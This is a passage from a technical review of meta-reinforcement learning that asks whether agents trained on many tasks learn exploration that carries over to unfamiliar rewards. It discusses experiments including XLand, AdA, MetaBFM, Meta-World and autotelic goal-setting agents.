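Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied whether agents recover if they have much more time. A meta-RL algorithm is consistent if, given unlimited data, it would find the best solution to any test task. Researchers usually count MAML as consistent because of its gradient steps, and RL² as inconsistent because nothing guarantees that its memory can represent an unfamiliar task. To see whether the theory holds in practice, Xiong and colleagues computed a score:

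$$c=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

R_adapted is the reward a meta-trained agent earns after adapting to the new task, R_scratch is the reward of an agent trained on that task from scratch, and R_untrained is the reward of a network with random weights. A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent ends up doing as well as the agent trained from scratch.

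In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a goal on its edge. All the training goals lie in one quarter of the circle and the test goals in another. In one version, the reward at every step depends on the distance to the goal, while in the other, the agent earns a reward only near the goal. The table also includes a running task with new target speeds. VariBAD is a memory-based method with a separate network that infers which task the agent is in.

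| Method | Reward at every distance | Reward only near the goal | New running speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| RL² | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| RL², also updating its weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| VariBAD, also updating its weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 |

The first navigation task tests whether an agent can use information about the goal, and the second tests whether it can also gather that information. In the first, a few steps in any direction reveal where the goal lies, because the reward changes with distance from it. RL² still did worse than an untrained network, so it failed to use the information it received. In the second task, the agent learns nothing until it finds the goal. MAML searched only where the training goals had been and never earned a reward, so its gradients stayed at zero and its weights never changed. VariBAD,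 trained on goals to the left and tested on goals to the right, followed the same path to the left every time. We would expect this from an agent that has learned a routine tied to its reward family.

Updating the weights helped VariBAD, apparently without teaching it to search. Xiong and colleagues found that the updates made its movements random, so it sometimes went the right way by chance. They attribute this to side effects of updating other parts of the agent, such as the network that infers the task. Adapting this way was also slow, with a budget of 5 million steps for a task that the original agent was meant to solve in a few episodes. They suggest developing agents that explore more widely when a task is unfamiliar, which none of the agents they tested did reliably.

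### Adding ordinary value learning

Another way to help a memory-based agent is to give it part of a conventional learning algorithm. *RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2025) runs such an algorithm alongside an RL² network, using the data collected so far to estimate each action's Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The network receives these estimates and a count of how often the agent has tried each action in its current state. With enough data, the action with the highest estimated Q-value is the best one in any task, so the network can use the estimates even when its history is unlike any from training. Many standard exploration rules also need only these estimates and counts.

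Bhatia and colleagues trained agents on 13-by-13 grids with obstacles, slippery tiles and deadly tiles, then tested them on altered grids. RL³ did better than RL² on grids with more obstacles, more deadly tiles, more water or goals placed only in corners. When most tiles stopped being slippery, both agents improved, but RL³ gained 80% more points, probably because Q-values are easier to estimate in a predictable environment. On bandits with a new distribution of payouts, RL³ did only slightly better, scoring 434.9 over 500 pulls against 430.2 for RL², with a standard error of 2.8 for each.

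Most of these changes affect how the environment behaves, and even the corner goals are still goals to reach in a grid. The Q-values summarise only what the agent has already found, so they wouldn't help an agent that keeps walking left while the reward is on the right. The counts could help by showing which actions the agent has rarely tried, but it's impossible to tell from total reward whether RL³ searched better or made better use of what it found.

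### Meta-World's held-out tasks

The benchmark *Meta-World* (2019) was a response to narrow tests, such as those that treat different running speeds as different tasks. It has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, including opening a drawer, closing a door and assembling parts. In its ML45 split, an agent trains on 45 tasks and then attempts the other five. ML10 has ten training tasks and also holds out five. The positions of objects and goals vary within each task. The standard meta-RL version replaces the goal's coordinates with zeros, so the agent has to infer them from its rewards.

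In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that MAML and RL² had only modest success on the held-out tasks after ten episodes of practice. MAML did about as well on them with ten training tasks as with 45. They also found that an undocumented change had replaced the benchmark's reward functions. The reward for successfully picking up and placing an object fell from about 1,200 per step to 10. Many published comparisons therefore mix results from different reward functions.

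The original reward functions are more alike than the task names suggest, because the designers wrote one for picking up and placing an object and modified it for each of the other tasks. The reward for reaching, for example, keeps the part for moving towards a target and drops the parts for handling an object. An agent on a held-out task may therefore earn reward for movements it practised in training, and the reward also guides it through the task step by step.

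More recent agents do much better. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate above 50% on the held-out tasks of ML10 and ML45. Its agent has one memory that is a small model, which keeps training during each episode, and another that stores a summary of every earlier episode. But in these tests the agent could see the goal's coordinates, so it mainly had to recognise the type of task. When Najar and colleagues switched off the small model's training during testing, performance barely changed on ML10 but fell sharply in a maze with a hidden goal, where the agent had to gather evidence by moving around.

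In a direct measure of exploration in the maze, METTA covered 45% of the accessible area, compared with 33% and 25% for two other agents, and its path overlapped less from one episode to the next. It explored well, but the maze used a familiar kind of reward. Performance was also good on the held-out Meta-World tasks, which were new but required little exploration, so neither result shows an agent exploring well for an unfamiliar kind of goal.

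### Behaviour foundation models

Grigsby and colleagues combined meta-RL with a method designed for unfamiliar rewards and called the result MetaBFM. A behaviour foundation model (BFM) learns how to pursue many possible goals before it receives any reward. It describes each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), called features, and each goal by a list of weights z, the goal vector. The reward for being in a state is the weighted sum

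$$r_z(s)=\phi(s)^{\top}z$$

The model also learns successor features, which add up the features a policy will encounter in future, counting later steps less:

$$\psi(s,a,z)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

Here π_z is the policy for goal vector z. Multiplying the successor features by the weights gives the total reward the policy can expect.

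Suppose one feature is 1 at the kitchen sink, another is 1 at the window, and each is 0 everywhere else. A policy passes the sink on its first step, reaches the window on its third and stays there. With γ = 0.9, its successor features are 1 for the sink and 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 for the window. If the new reward is −1 at the sink and 2 at the window, the policy's value is −1 + 2 × 8.1 = 15.2. The agent can calculate this without practising under the new reward. It already has a policy for going to the window because it learns policies for many different goal vectors during training.

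To find the right goal vector, the agent needs some states and the rewards it received there. It then chooses the z that best predicts those rewards:

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_z\sum_i\big(r_i-\phi(s_i)^{\top}z\big)^2$$

Earlier BFMs usually relied on an existing dataset for reward inference, but MetaBFM collects its own data and draws its goal vectors by Thompson sampling. If the agent hasn't been to the window, it is unsure of the window's weight, so some draws will send it there. Reward inference therefore includes a way to explore, but the designers supplied it.

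A BFM's goal vector can represent only rewards that are roughly weighted sums of the learned features. BFMs also need training data that cover many states, and they do much worse when they have to collect those data themselves. A standard BFM averages over different environments instead of adapting to each one. MetaBFM addresses this with a separate network that uses the agent's recent movements to estimate how the current environment behaves.

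### One agent with three modes

MetaBFM trains one policy to maximise a mixture of two values:

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{SF}+\alpha\,Q_R$$

Q_SF is the value calculated from successor features. Q_R is the expected total of another reward, (1 − β)r_i + βr_e, where r_e is the task reward and r_i is an intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward combines a bonus for states that are new within the current trial with a bonus for errors in predicting how the environment behaves. During training, α and β vary at random and the policy receives them as inputs, so the experimenters can choose a mode in testing by setting them.

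| Mode | α | β | What the policy pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-following | 1 | 1 | Task reward, as in ordinary meta-RL |
| Exploration | 1 | 0 | New states and poorly predicted movements |
| Reward inference | 0 | 0 | The goal vector inferred from observed rewards |

Reward-following mode is the most relevant to this report's question because in that mode the agent has learned to explore from task rewards. In exploration mode, the agent pursues a bonus that the designers wrote. It cannot respond to the task reward because the network multiplies the output of the layers that process that reward by β, which is 0 in this mode.

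### New rewards in grids, wind and walking bodies

Grigsby and colleagues first used ColorGrid, a grid where each cell has a different reward and the agent should find the best cell and stay there. The agent doesn't see its true position. A hidden rearrangement scrambles the cells' labels, so stepping across a boundary can make the agent appear to jump to the other side of the grid. The agent has to learn both how its movements work and which cell has the highest reward.

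The MetaBFM experiments varied the number of scrambled grids and reward functions in training, then gave the agents six episodes in new tasks. Ordinary meta-RL needed many of both to do well on unfamiliar combinations, and it overfitted to the training rewards when there were few. A standard BFM adapted to new rewards in a single grid but failed when training included several grids. MetaBFM did well in reward inference mode when there were few training rewards, and it matched ordinary meta-RL in reward-following mode when there were many. However, the test rewards were random numbers drawn in the same way as the training rewards, so they belonged to the same family.

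ColorGrid also tested an early version of the agent in a smaller grid with sparse rewards. The agent did better when it first explored under the intrinsic reward and then inferred the goal than when it relied on reward inference throughout.

In the Wind environment, an agent crosses an open plane while a hidden wind pushes it off course. The goals lie on a circle around the starting point, and training excluded those in the upper-left quarter. MetaBFM nearly matched ordinary meta-RL on goals in the other three quarters. Reward inference did much better than ordinary meta-RL on goals in the excluded quarter and kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training trials lasted only three.

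An agent doesn't have to search much here, because the reward depends on the distance to the goal everywhere on the plane. The agent starts one unit away and receives about 0.37 per step. Moving half a unit towards the goal raises this to 0.61, and moving half a unit away lowers it to 0.22, so even an agent that heads for the wrong quarter gets evidence of its mistake. Ordinary meta-RL therefore fails mostly at using information, as RL² did in the first navigation task of Xiong and colleagues. A reward given only at the goal would test search better, but Grigsby and colleagues did not include one in this environment.

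The two-legged walker faced a larger change in reward. It was trained on 10,000 bodies with different proportions, joints, motors and ground friction, but with only one reward, for walking forward upright at 1 metre per second or faster. On new bodies, reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-RL on walking and on the closely related rewards for standing and running.

The other three rewards were for crouching, walking in a crouch and walking backward. For crouching, the torso had to be between 0.6 and 0.9 metres high, whereas the walking reward required more than 1.2 metres. For walking backward, an upright walker earned nothing at full forward speed, half the maximum when standing still and the maximum at full backward speed. Ordinary meta-RL did not respond to any of these rewards. Reward inference kept improving well beyond the two episodes of a training trial, but was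 clearly worse than reward-following mode at ordinary walking.

The ordinary agent was trained with only one reward, so it had to learn to identify its body but not its goal. The theory of Bayes-optimal exploration predicts its failure on new rewards, and that failure doesn't show what an agent trained on a wide range of rewards would do. Reward inference succeeded because the designers had trained it on many imagined goals and given it a general method for fitting new ones.

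### When gathering and using come apart

Grigsby and colleagues used the harder version of ML45, which has hidden goals. Each of the 45 training tasks had 100 goal positions. To save computation, they started with demonstrations from an agent that had already trained for several days, and trained MetaBFM only once, so the results could partly reflect chance.

MetaBFM's reward-following mode did about as well as ordinary meta-RL on the training tasks, but both reward-following and reward inference failed on the five held-out tasks. Reward inference had almost no success there at any setting of its sampling noise, even though it improved steadily on the training tasks for 25 episodes.

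This failure could have several causes. The agent might not have found the relevant objects, its features might not have been able to represent the new rewards, or it might have understood the goal but been unable to handle the objects. To narrow these down, Grigsby and colleagues replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. Each step paid

$$10\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d}{1.2}\right)$$

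where d is the distance to the point in metres. Within 5 centimetres, the agent earned 20 instead.

Reward inference worked on this new reward, and its success rate rose long after the two episodes the agent had trained for. Reward-following mode stayed near chance and mostly repeated its first attempt. Exploration mode also stayed near chance, although the gripper reached new parts of the table in every episode.

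The agent had probably gathered more than enough information in exploration mode to solve the task. The distance to the target can be calculated from the reward at every step, and a planner that knew the formula could locate the target from four readings taken at positions not all in one plane. The agent explored widely but couldn't use what it found, because its settings shut out the task reward. Judging it by total reward would therefore make it look as though it had failed to explore. An experimenter could test the quality of its exploration on the held-out tasks by running reward inference on its observations or giving them to a stronger planner.

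The goal-reaching test was also favourable to reward inference. The researchers chose only targets near places the gripper had visited in exploration mode, to ensure that the agent had relevant training data. The result shows that the agent can use a new reward to choose among movements it already knows. The held-out manipulation tasks may require the agent to move objects in ways it never learned, and moving the gripper all over the table doesn't teach it to do that.

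Exploration mode resembles a general drive because the agent keeps looking for new states whether or not this earns task reward, but the designers created this behaviour with a bonus and turned it on by setting β to 0. The mode trained on task rewards showed no such tendency. Repeating a first attempt is sensible when it has worked, as it often had on the training tasks, but this mode also failed to find the hidden point when its old behaviour stopped earning reward.

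Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose α and β, and suggest using validation tasks or a rule that adjusts them during testing. An agent with a transferable skill would have to choose them itself.

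## Agents trained on millions of games and tested on new ones

The walker that Grigsby and colleagues trained had only one reward function. An obvious remedy is to vary the rewards widely in training. Researchers at DeepMind tried this with an agent for the XLand games in 2021 and with a successor, AdA, in 2023. Both played a far wider range of games than the meta-trained agents described so far.

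### Goals made from 212 statements

XLand's games take place among platforms, ramps and loose objects, which up to three players see in first person. Stooke and colleagues built its goals from 212 basic predicates. Each predicate states one of four relations (near, on, seeing or holding) between two things, which can be movable objects, coloured floors, the player or an opponent. A goal has up to three options, and satisfying any one of them earns the reward. An option lists up to three predicates, some of them negated, that must all hold at once. The reward in state s under goal g is therefore

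$$r_g(s)=\max_i\,\min_j\,\phi_{ij}(s)$$

where φ_ij(s) is 1 if the jth predicate of option i holds in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum acts as "and", and the maximum acts as "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. With three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

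The agent receives its goal in coded form, along with its view of the world. It does not observe its reward or the other players' goals. If its goal is to have the black cube on the orange floor, it has to find both and then recognise from what it sees that it has succeeded. Unlike an RL² agent, it doesn't have to discover its goal. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

### An objective chosen to encourage exploration

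Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training program kept a task only if the agent did better on it than a random policy but had not yet mastered it. The program adjusted these thresholds during training. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents this way, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

The first two generations did not train on the ordinary reward. They used an objective called self reward-play:

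$$r^{\text{srp}}_t=|r_t-r_{t-1}|$$

Under self reward-play, the agent earns 1 whenever its goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied, or back again. If the goal is to have a cube on the orange floor, the agent has to repeatedly put the cube there and take it off to keep earning reward. Under the ordinary reward, by contrast, an agent that can't observe its reward risks losing it whenever it moves something, which discourages it from touching anything.

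Stooke and colleagues measured how much this helped by tracking participation, the share of tasks in which an agent earns reward on at least one step. With self reward-play and task selection, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. It was considerably lower when they removed parts of the method, and an agent trained without any of those parts learned no meaningful policy.

Self reward-play produced agents that reached almost every goal but often did not stay there. The last three generations used the ordinary reward instead, which corrected much of this problem. The scores in the table are relative to the best mixture of trained agents on the same game, so they can exceed 100%.

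| Result on the test tasks | After two generations | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

Later generations also learned how to search from earlier ones. For its first 4 billion steps, a new agent imitated its teacher only on steps where it was not earning reward, so it copied how the teacher looked for a goal but not what the teacher did after reaching one. XLand is therefore weak evidence that task rewards alone lead agents to explore, since its designers used a separate objective to start the exploration and imitation to preserve it.

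### What the hold-out kept out of training

Stooke and colleagues say they held out all games within "a certain distance" of the test games, but the rule in their appendix is weaker. Their program rejected a training game only if it was the same as a test game or became the same after swapping object colours. It also rejected any training world that matched a test world.

A training game could differ from a test game by a single predicate. For example, the goals "A and B and C" and "A and B and D" have different truth values in only two of the 16 predicate states, so the distance between them is 0.125 by XLand's metric.

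The rule also compared whole games, which include a goal for every player, so the agent could have trained on exactly the goal it had in a test if the other player's goal was different. For example, hide and seek, in which the seeker has to keep the hider in view, never occurred in training. But Stooke and colleagues point out that the agent did play training games in which it had to see another player who was pursuing some other goal. The seeker's reward function was therefore familiar, and only the opponent's behaviour was new.

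In capture the flag, the agent has to bring the opponent's cube to its own base and keep its own cube there. Capture the flag was not among the 700,000 training games. But having a particular cube on a particular floor is one of the 212 predicates, so the agent had a familiar kind of goal, with an opponent trying to do the reverse.

The test set contained 1,678 pairs of games and worlds. The agent played each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks, and earned some reward in 95% of them. Nearly all the others required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor, which people could not do either, and a fault in the physics simulation made one more impossible. Excluding these, participation was 100%. But a single rewarded step out of 900 counts as participation, so the 10th-percentile score of 82% is more impressive.

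### Trial and error that stops

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and watched how the agent behaved. In one recorded game, it had three cubes and had to get the black and yellow ones near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is to put them in a row with purple in the middle. The agent first pushed all three together, then alternated between looking at the result and rearranging the cubes for most of a minute. When the cubes happened to land in a suitable arrangement, it looked once more and left them alone.

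The agent couldn't observe its reward, so it must have stopped for some other reason. Its internal activity suggests that it recognised the goal. From that activity, Stooke and colleagues could tell with at least 80% accuracy whether the goal held. They could not determine the truth of all the predicates in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing. The agent apparently tracked mainly what mattered to its current plan, as we would expect if training had favoured the value of information over information gain.

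This is how an agent with a transferable skill should behave, but it is one game out of thousands, and Stooke and colleagues only suggest that such experimenting could be a general fallback. In another of their recordings, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high platform with no ramp, although every training world had ramps wherever they were needed. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the platform, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed up. It might have been looking for a ramp, or just moving objects around for lack of a better option. This success may have been lucky, because the agent never earned any reward in six of the 42 hand-written tasks, including a climbing task with much the same description.

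Another experiment bears on whether the agent gathers information beyond what its goal requires. In 500 simple tasks, the experimenters gave it one goal for the first minute and then switched to another. It scored almost exactly as well on the second goal as a copy whose memory they had wiped at the switch. Stooke and colleagues rightly present this as robustness to changing goals, but it also means that what the agent saw in the first minute was of little use to it afterwards. If it had a drive to learn about its surroundings, we might expect it to know by then where many of the other objects were, though the second goals may have been too easy for that knowledge to make a difference.

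We learn more about how the agent handles unusual goals from its failures. In one task, it earns reward when the other player stands on a particular floor. The other player is programmed to follow it, so the agent only has to walk there. It could discover this by moving around and watching how the other player responds, but it never does. After 100 million more steps of training, which took about half an hour, it reliably led the other player to the floor in the easier version of the task. It was evidently capable of the movements but had not tried the right experiment. It had probably had little practice with such goals, because the training program discarded tasks in which the agent could not beat a random policy.

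In other tasks the agent fell into a chasm it could not climb out of. No training world contained such a trap, so the agent had no reason during training to check before stepping off an edge.

### Rules that the agent has to discover

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, changed XLand to give the agent more to discover. Their games have production rules, each with a condition and a result. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple pyramid might appear. The game can show these rules to the agent, or hide some or all of them.

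The agent AdA plays each task several times from nearly the same starting position and keeps its memory between attempts, much as RL² does, but it uses a Transformer instead of a recurrent network. Unlike the first XLand agent, it observes its reward and trained without self reward-play. Early in training it imitated a smaller agent, but that agent had also learned only from task rewards. AdA is therefore much better evidence than its predecessor that ordinary rewards, over enough tasks, can teach an agent to explore.

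To make a training task, the program picked a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that would produce the objects the goal required. It also added as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up something AdA needs and make the task impossible to finish. Bauer and colleagues included the dead ends so that AdA would have to find the right rules instead of triggering every rule it could.

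The hand-written task Wrong Pair Disappears shows what AdA learned. AdA has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. In its first attempts, AdA tries different combinations of objects until it finds the solution or reaches a dead end. Once it has succeeded, it takes a shorter route to collect the right objects. When given eight attempts, AdA did nearly as well on the last one as a copy trained further on the hand-written tasks.

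The main test used 1,000 tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, with new worlds and new combinations of goals and rules. Bauer and colleagues scored only the last attempt, which left AdA free to explore in the earlier ones. On over 80% of the tasks, AdA did better when it had more attempts. The second attempt brought the largest gain. Scores kept rising up to 13 attempts, although training had never allowed more than six.

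"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks. The people first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls. Each person then had a fixed number of attempts at each task, between one and eight, because an experimenter can't reset a person's memory. Both AdA and the people improved with more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, particularly over the first few. The absolute scores are less comparable because some people reported that the game lagged.

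AdA receives the number of attempts it has left, yet it earned the same on its first attempt whether that was its only one or the first of eight. This is evidence against a flexible exploration skill, because an agent with more attempts left should be more willing to earn less on the first in order to explore. Bauer and colleagues say that AdA's behaviour may be the best possible in these tasks. It may also be a result of training, which counted the rewards from every attempt and discounted later ones, so giving up reward on the first attempt rarely increased the total.

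Some of the hand-written tasks make investigation harmful. In Don't Peek, the player earns reward from the start, but looking at any object destroys it and ends the reward, so the best policy is to look at the sky. Tasks like this could be used to test for a general drive to explore. Any agent might look around in its first attempt, since that is how it normally finds things. An agent that had only learned exploration as a skill would stop after losing its reward a few times, while one with a strong enough drive would keep looking.

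### A tool that AdA could not learn to use

In the task Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but picking up or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. People could do this, but AdA couldn't. Bauer and colleagues note that having to use one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand.

AdA might have failed because it never discovered the solution or because it couldn't have used the solution anyway. Bauer and colleagues helped separate these explanations by having a skilled person play the first attempt while AdA's memory recorded it, then handing control to AdA. It still failed at Spacer Tool. Even an agent trained further on the hand-written tasks could not do it, so exploration was not the only obstacle.

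The same experiment gave the opposite result on a task in which the agent has to choose between paths to a yellow cube and a black cube. AdA tended to head for the black cube even when its goal was the yellow one, perhaps because it had learned a preference for black cubes or for turning left in training. After a demonstration, it went straight to the yellow cube, so it already had the necessary abilities but had been exploring the wrong path.

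### New rules, familiar rewards

Bauer and colleagues trained agents on two pools of tasks, one of 200 million (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) and one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds combined with 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new test tasks, especially at the 20th percentile, and the gain was greater for the larger of two networks.

However, the larger pool added rules and layouts but hardly any new reward functions. AdA's goals are simpler than those of the first XLand agent, as each consists of one predicate or its negation. Four relations, 12 kinds of object and two players allow fewer than 1,600 such goals. Even the smaller pool had 50,000 games, so a typical goal would have appeared in dozens of them, combined with different rules. AdA's results are strong evidence that learned exploration transfers to environments that work in unfamiliar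 ways, but they provide little evidence about whether it transfers to unfamiliar rewards, because nearly every test gave AdA a goal it had pursued before.

The first XLand agent faced new reward functions, but all of them were new combinations of familiar predicates, so it showed wide transfer within one family of rewards. A goal involving slabs would have been a modest step outside that family. Slabs lie around in the worlds and can serve as ramps, but none of the 212 predicates involves them. The agent could not have attempted such a goal without more training, because its goal encoding has no established way to refer to a slab and it doesn't observe rewards from which it could infer the goal. AdA does observe its rewards, so an experimenter could hide its goal and reward it for something else entirely. Bauer and colleagues hid the rules from AdA but always showed it the goal.

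### Could one family contain every goal that matters?

One could argue that a useful agent doesn't need to transfer outside a family this large. Any logical combination of predicates can be written as options joined by "or", given enough options, and designers can add predicates to the list. If people mostly want things found, moved and arranged, a large enough family will contain most of what they ask for. A broad family also requires less exploration here than it did for the agent with the boxes and the lamp, because an XLand agent is given its goal at the start and can look only for what the goal involves.

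This is reasonable engineering advice, and the 2021 results support it, but the number of goals is a poor guide to how varied the information is that the agent has to find. Most of the 10¹⁸ goals depend on where a few objects, floors and players are. For a large share of them, it would be adequate exploration to look around until the things named in the goal come into view. By the measures described earlier, many of these rewards are far apart, but the information they require overlaps heavily. An agent could therefore score highly across the whole family with a fairly narrow way of searching.

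There are also goals that no combination of these predicates can express, such as visiting every room, because the reward depends only on the present state. The agent's exploration can also fall short on goals that the predicates do express. In the following task, the goal was to have the opponent on a given floor, which is one of the 212 predicates. Achieving it required the agent to study another player's habits, and its exploration did not extend to that. To train a more general explorer, designers would have to vary what the agent needs to learn as well as what it needs to achieve.

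### Later generators of games

More recent projects generate games in other ways. *GREMLIN* (2026) uses random neural networks as games and trains a learning rule on them, rather than a policy. In the one run it describes, structured random games produced a more useful rule, but DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015, still did better on most games. It is not yet known whether the improvement carries over to games designed by people. Like the curiosity programs of Alet and colleagues, *GREMLIN* would transfer a rule for learning rather than a learned way of exploring.

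Language models have made it possible to write much more varied games. *PlayTrain* (2026) is a framework for training agents on JavaScript games generated by language models, which need not share a fixed list of predicates. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes training language models themselves on an enormous space of games, chosen one after another for the new skills they add. It leaves the problem of how to train the system that chooses the games to later work.

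An agent can also set its own training goals. ULEE does this in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-world environment related to XLand, and is then tested on goals it did not set.

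## Agents that set their own goals, tested on goals set by others

The designers of XLand wrote a list of 212 predicates, and every goal their agent pursued came from that list. An autotelic agent instead generates its own training goals, learns by trying to reach them, and rewards itself for success rather than novelty. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) proposed the term, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". For example, an autotelic agent in a kitchen might decide to open the top cupboard, try a few ways of reaching it, and check whether the door has moved.

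Practicing on goals it sets itself could teach an agent to explore broadly without anyone having to list the goals. To find out whether this works, researchers have to test the agent on goals somebody else chose.

### Choosing, attempting and scoring a goal

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact code for the goal, such as target coordinates or an encoded sentence, and R_g is a function that scores the agent's progress. Every goal the agent sets therefore comes with its own reward function.

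At the start of an episode, the agent observes its surroundings and a goal sampler picks a goal. The policy receives the goal's code, z_g, and acts until the episode ends. The agent then scores the attempt with the goal's scoring function, R_g, updates the policy and adjusts the sampler. More advanced versions also learn the codes and scoring functions. The agent can also learn from failed attempts by relabeling them. If the goal was to put a cup on the table but the agent dropped it in the sink, it can count the attempt as a success at putting the cup in the sink.

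The sampler matters because many possible goals are trivial or impossible. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a small language model in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent grows plants and animals. About 80% of the goals were impossible in the scene provided, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants that the process starts with. Their sampler favours goals on which the agent's ability is changing:

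$$ALP(g)=\big|C_{\text{now}}(g)-C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\big|$$

where C(g) is the agent's predicted chance of achieving g. If the chance of growing a carrot has risen from 20% to 50%, that goal scores 0.3. A goal the agent always achieves and one it can never achieve both score 0. With 25,000 goals, this was the only sampler that reached 90% success in all four families of possible goals without an expert first sorting the goals into groups.

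### When the policy needs to know its goal

Most autotelic agents learn a goal-conditioned policy, which takes an encoding of the goal as an input. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) lists three situations in which such a policy is of little use: the agent may not know the goal and have to discover it, there may be no suitable way to encode the goal, or the encoding may be too unfamiliar for the policy to interpret. A cook trained on photographs of finished dishes would struggle with a request to make the kitchen safe, and would struggle more if the only guidance was a score at the end.

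Researchers therefore usually test these agents on goals in a familiar format. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022) let pairs of agents choose goals from a fixed list during training, then assigned both agents the same goal from that list in the test. Gaven and colleagues held some goals out of training, but these belonged to the same four families as the training goals, and the prompt stated them in words. The agent also saw the whole scene from the start, so it had nothing to search for. Tests like these measure whether an agent can carry out a goal but provide little evidence about whether it can find one.

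Colas and colleagues add that a held-out set reflects what the experimenter considers relevant. This is a risk when testing transfer, because an experimenter who designed the agent's goal codes will probably think of test goals that those codes can express.

### Asymmetric self-play

In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI trained two policies, Alice and Bob, to control a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects on a table, and the arrangement she leaves becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same initial arrangement as Alice and has to reproduce her result. Alice earns 5 points if he fails and none if he succeeds, apart from small adjustments for valid and invalid goals. This reward trains her to set goals that Bob can't yet reach, and each goal is possible because she has already reached it herself.

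Bob trained only on Alice's goals and then faced tasks that people had designed, including stacking blocks, setting a table and assembling a tangram puzzle. He solved many of them without further training, but had difficulty stacking more than three blocks and rolling balls. Policies that trained directly on the four tasks involving blocks did worse, and never learned to pick up or stack blocks even with a hand-designed progression from easy to hard.

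Whenever Bob failed, he also learned by imitating Alice's demonstration. When trained without this imitation, he failed every held-out task, so his success is partly the result of Alice's exploration. He also received the exact target position of every object, so he never had to work out the goal. The held-out tasks had unfamiliar shapes and purposes, but each still required Bob to arrange objects on a table.

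Bob learned faster and more reliably when each episode contained five goals instead of one. Plappert and colleagues suggest that Bob's memory may have stored information about the environment from earlier attempts. This would be a form of learned information gathering, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Learning to discover the goal

Unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning gives the policy no goal. According to Grigsby and colleagues, standard meta-RL trains on tasks with rewards, while the unsupervised kind learns from reward-free interaction and encounters task rewards only in testing. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the approach in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They point out that goal-reaching agents never learn to explore to find out which goal they should reach, because they are always given the goal.

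Their method generates training rewards with DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". DIAYN is an example of the skill discovery described earlier, with a different behaviour for each label z. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state s and estimates the probability D(z|s) that the agent was following label z. Gupta and colleagues discard the skills that DIAYN learns but keep the discriminator. For each label it defines a reward function,

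$$r_z(s)=\log D(z\mid s)$$

and MAML then trains on these reward functions as though a person had written them.

They also worked out which training goals are best when nobody knows the test goals. Suppose an agent can open one of eight boxes per episode, and the prize stays in place between episodes. The agent picks boxes at random with fixed probabilities until it finds the prize, then returns to that box every time. If ρ(g) is the probability of trying box g, finding a prize there takes 1/ρ(g) episodes on average. When the prize is in box g with probability p(g), the average search is shortest if

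$$\rho(g)\propto\sqrt{p(g)}$$

If boxes 1 to 4 share 90% of the prizes equally and boxes 5 to 8 share the rest equally, the agent should try each of the first four three times as often as each of the others. It then finds the prize in 6.4 episodes on average, compared with 8 for an agent that tries all the boxes equally often. But a prize in one of the last four boxes takes an average of 16 episodes to find, so if the prize could be in any box, trying them all equally often gives the shortest average search in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues prove that this strategy has the best worst case for goal-reaching tasks in deterministic environments. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an objective like DIAYN's produces evenly spread goals.

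The proof covers only agents that remember nothing until they find the goal. An agent that remembered which boxes were empty would need 4.5 episodes on average instead of 8, so the result leaves out much of what makes exploration intelligent. Gupta and colleagues extend the result to arbitrary rewards by treating each task as guessing one correct sequence of actions. Trying every sequence equally often may be the safest strategy for an agent without memory, but it would hardly ever succeed, because four actions and ten steps give over a million sequences.

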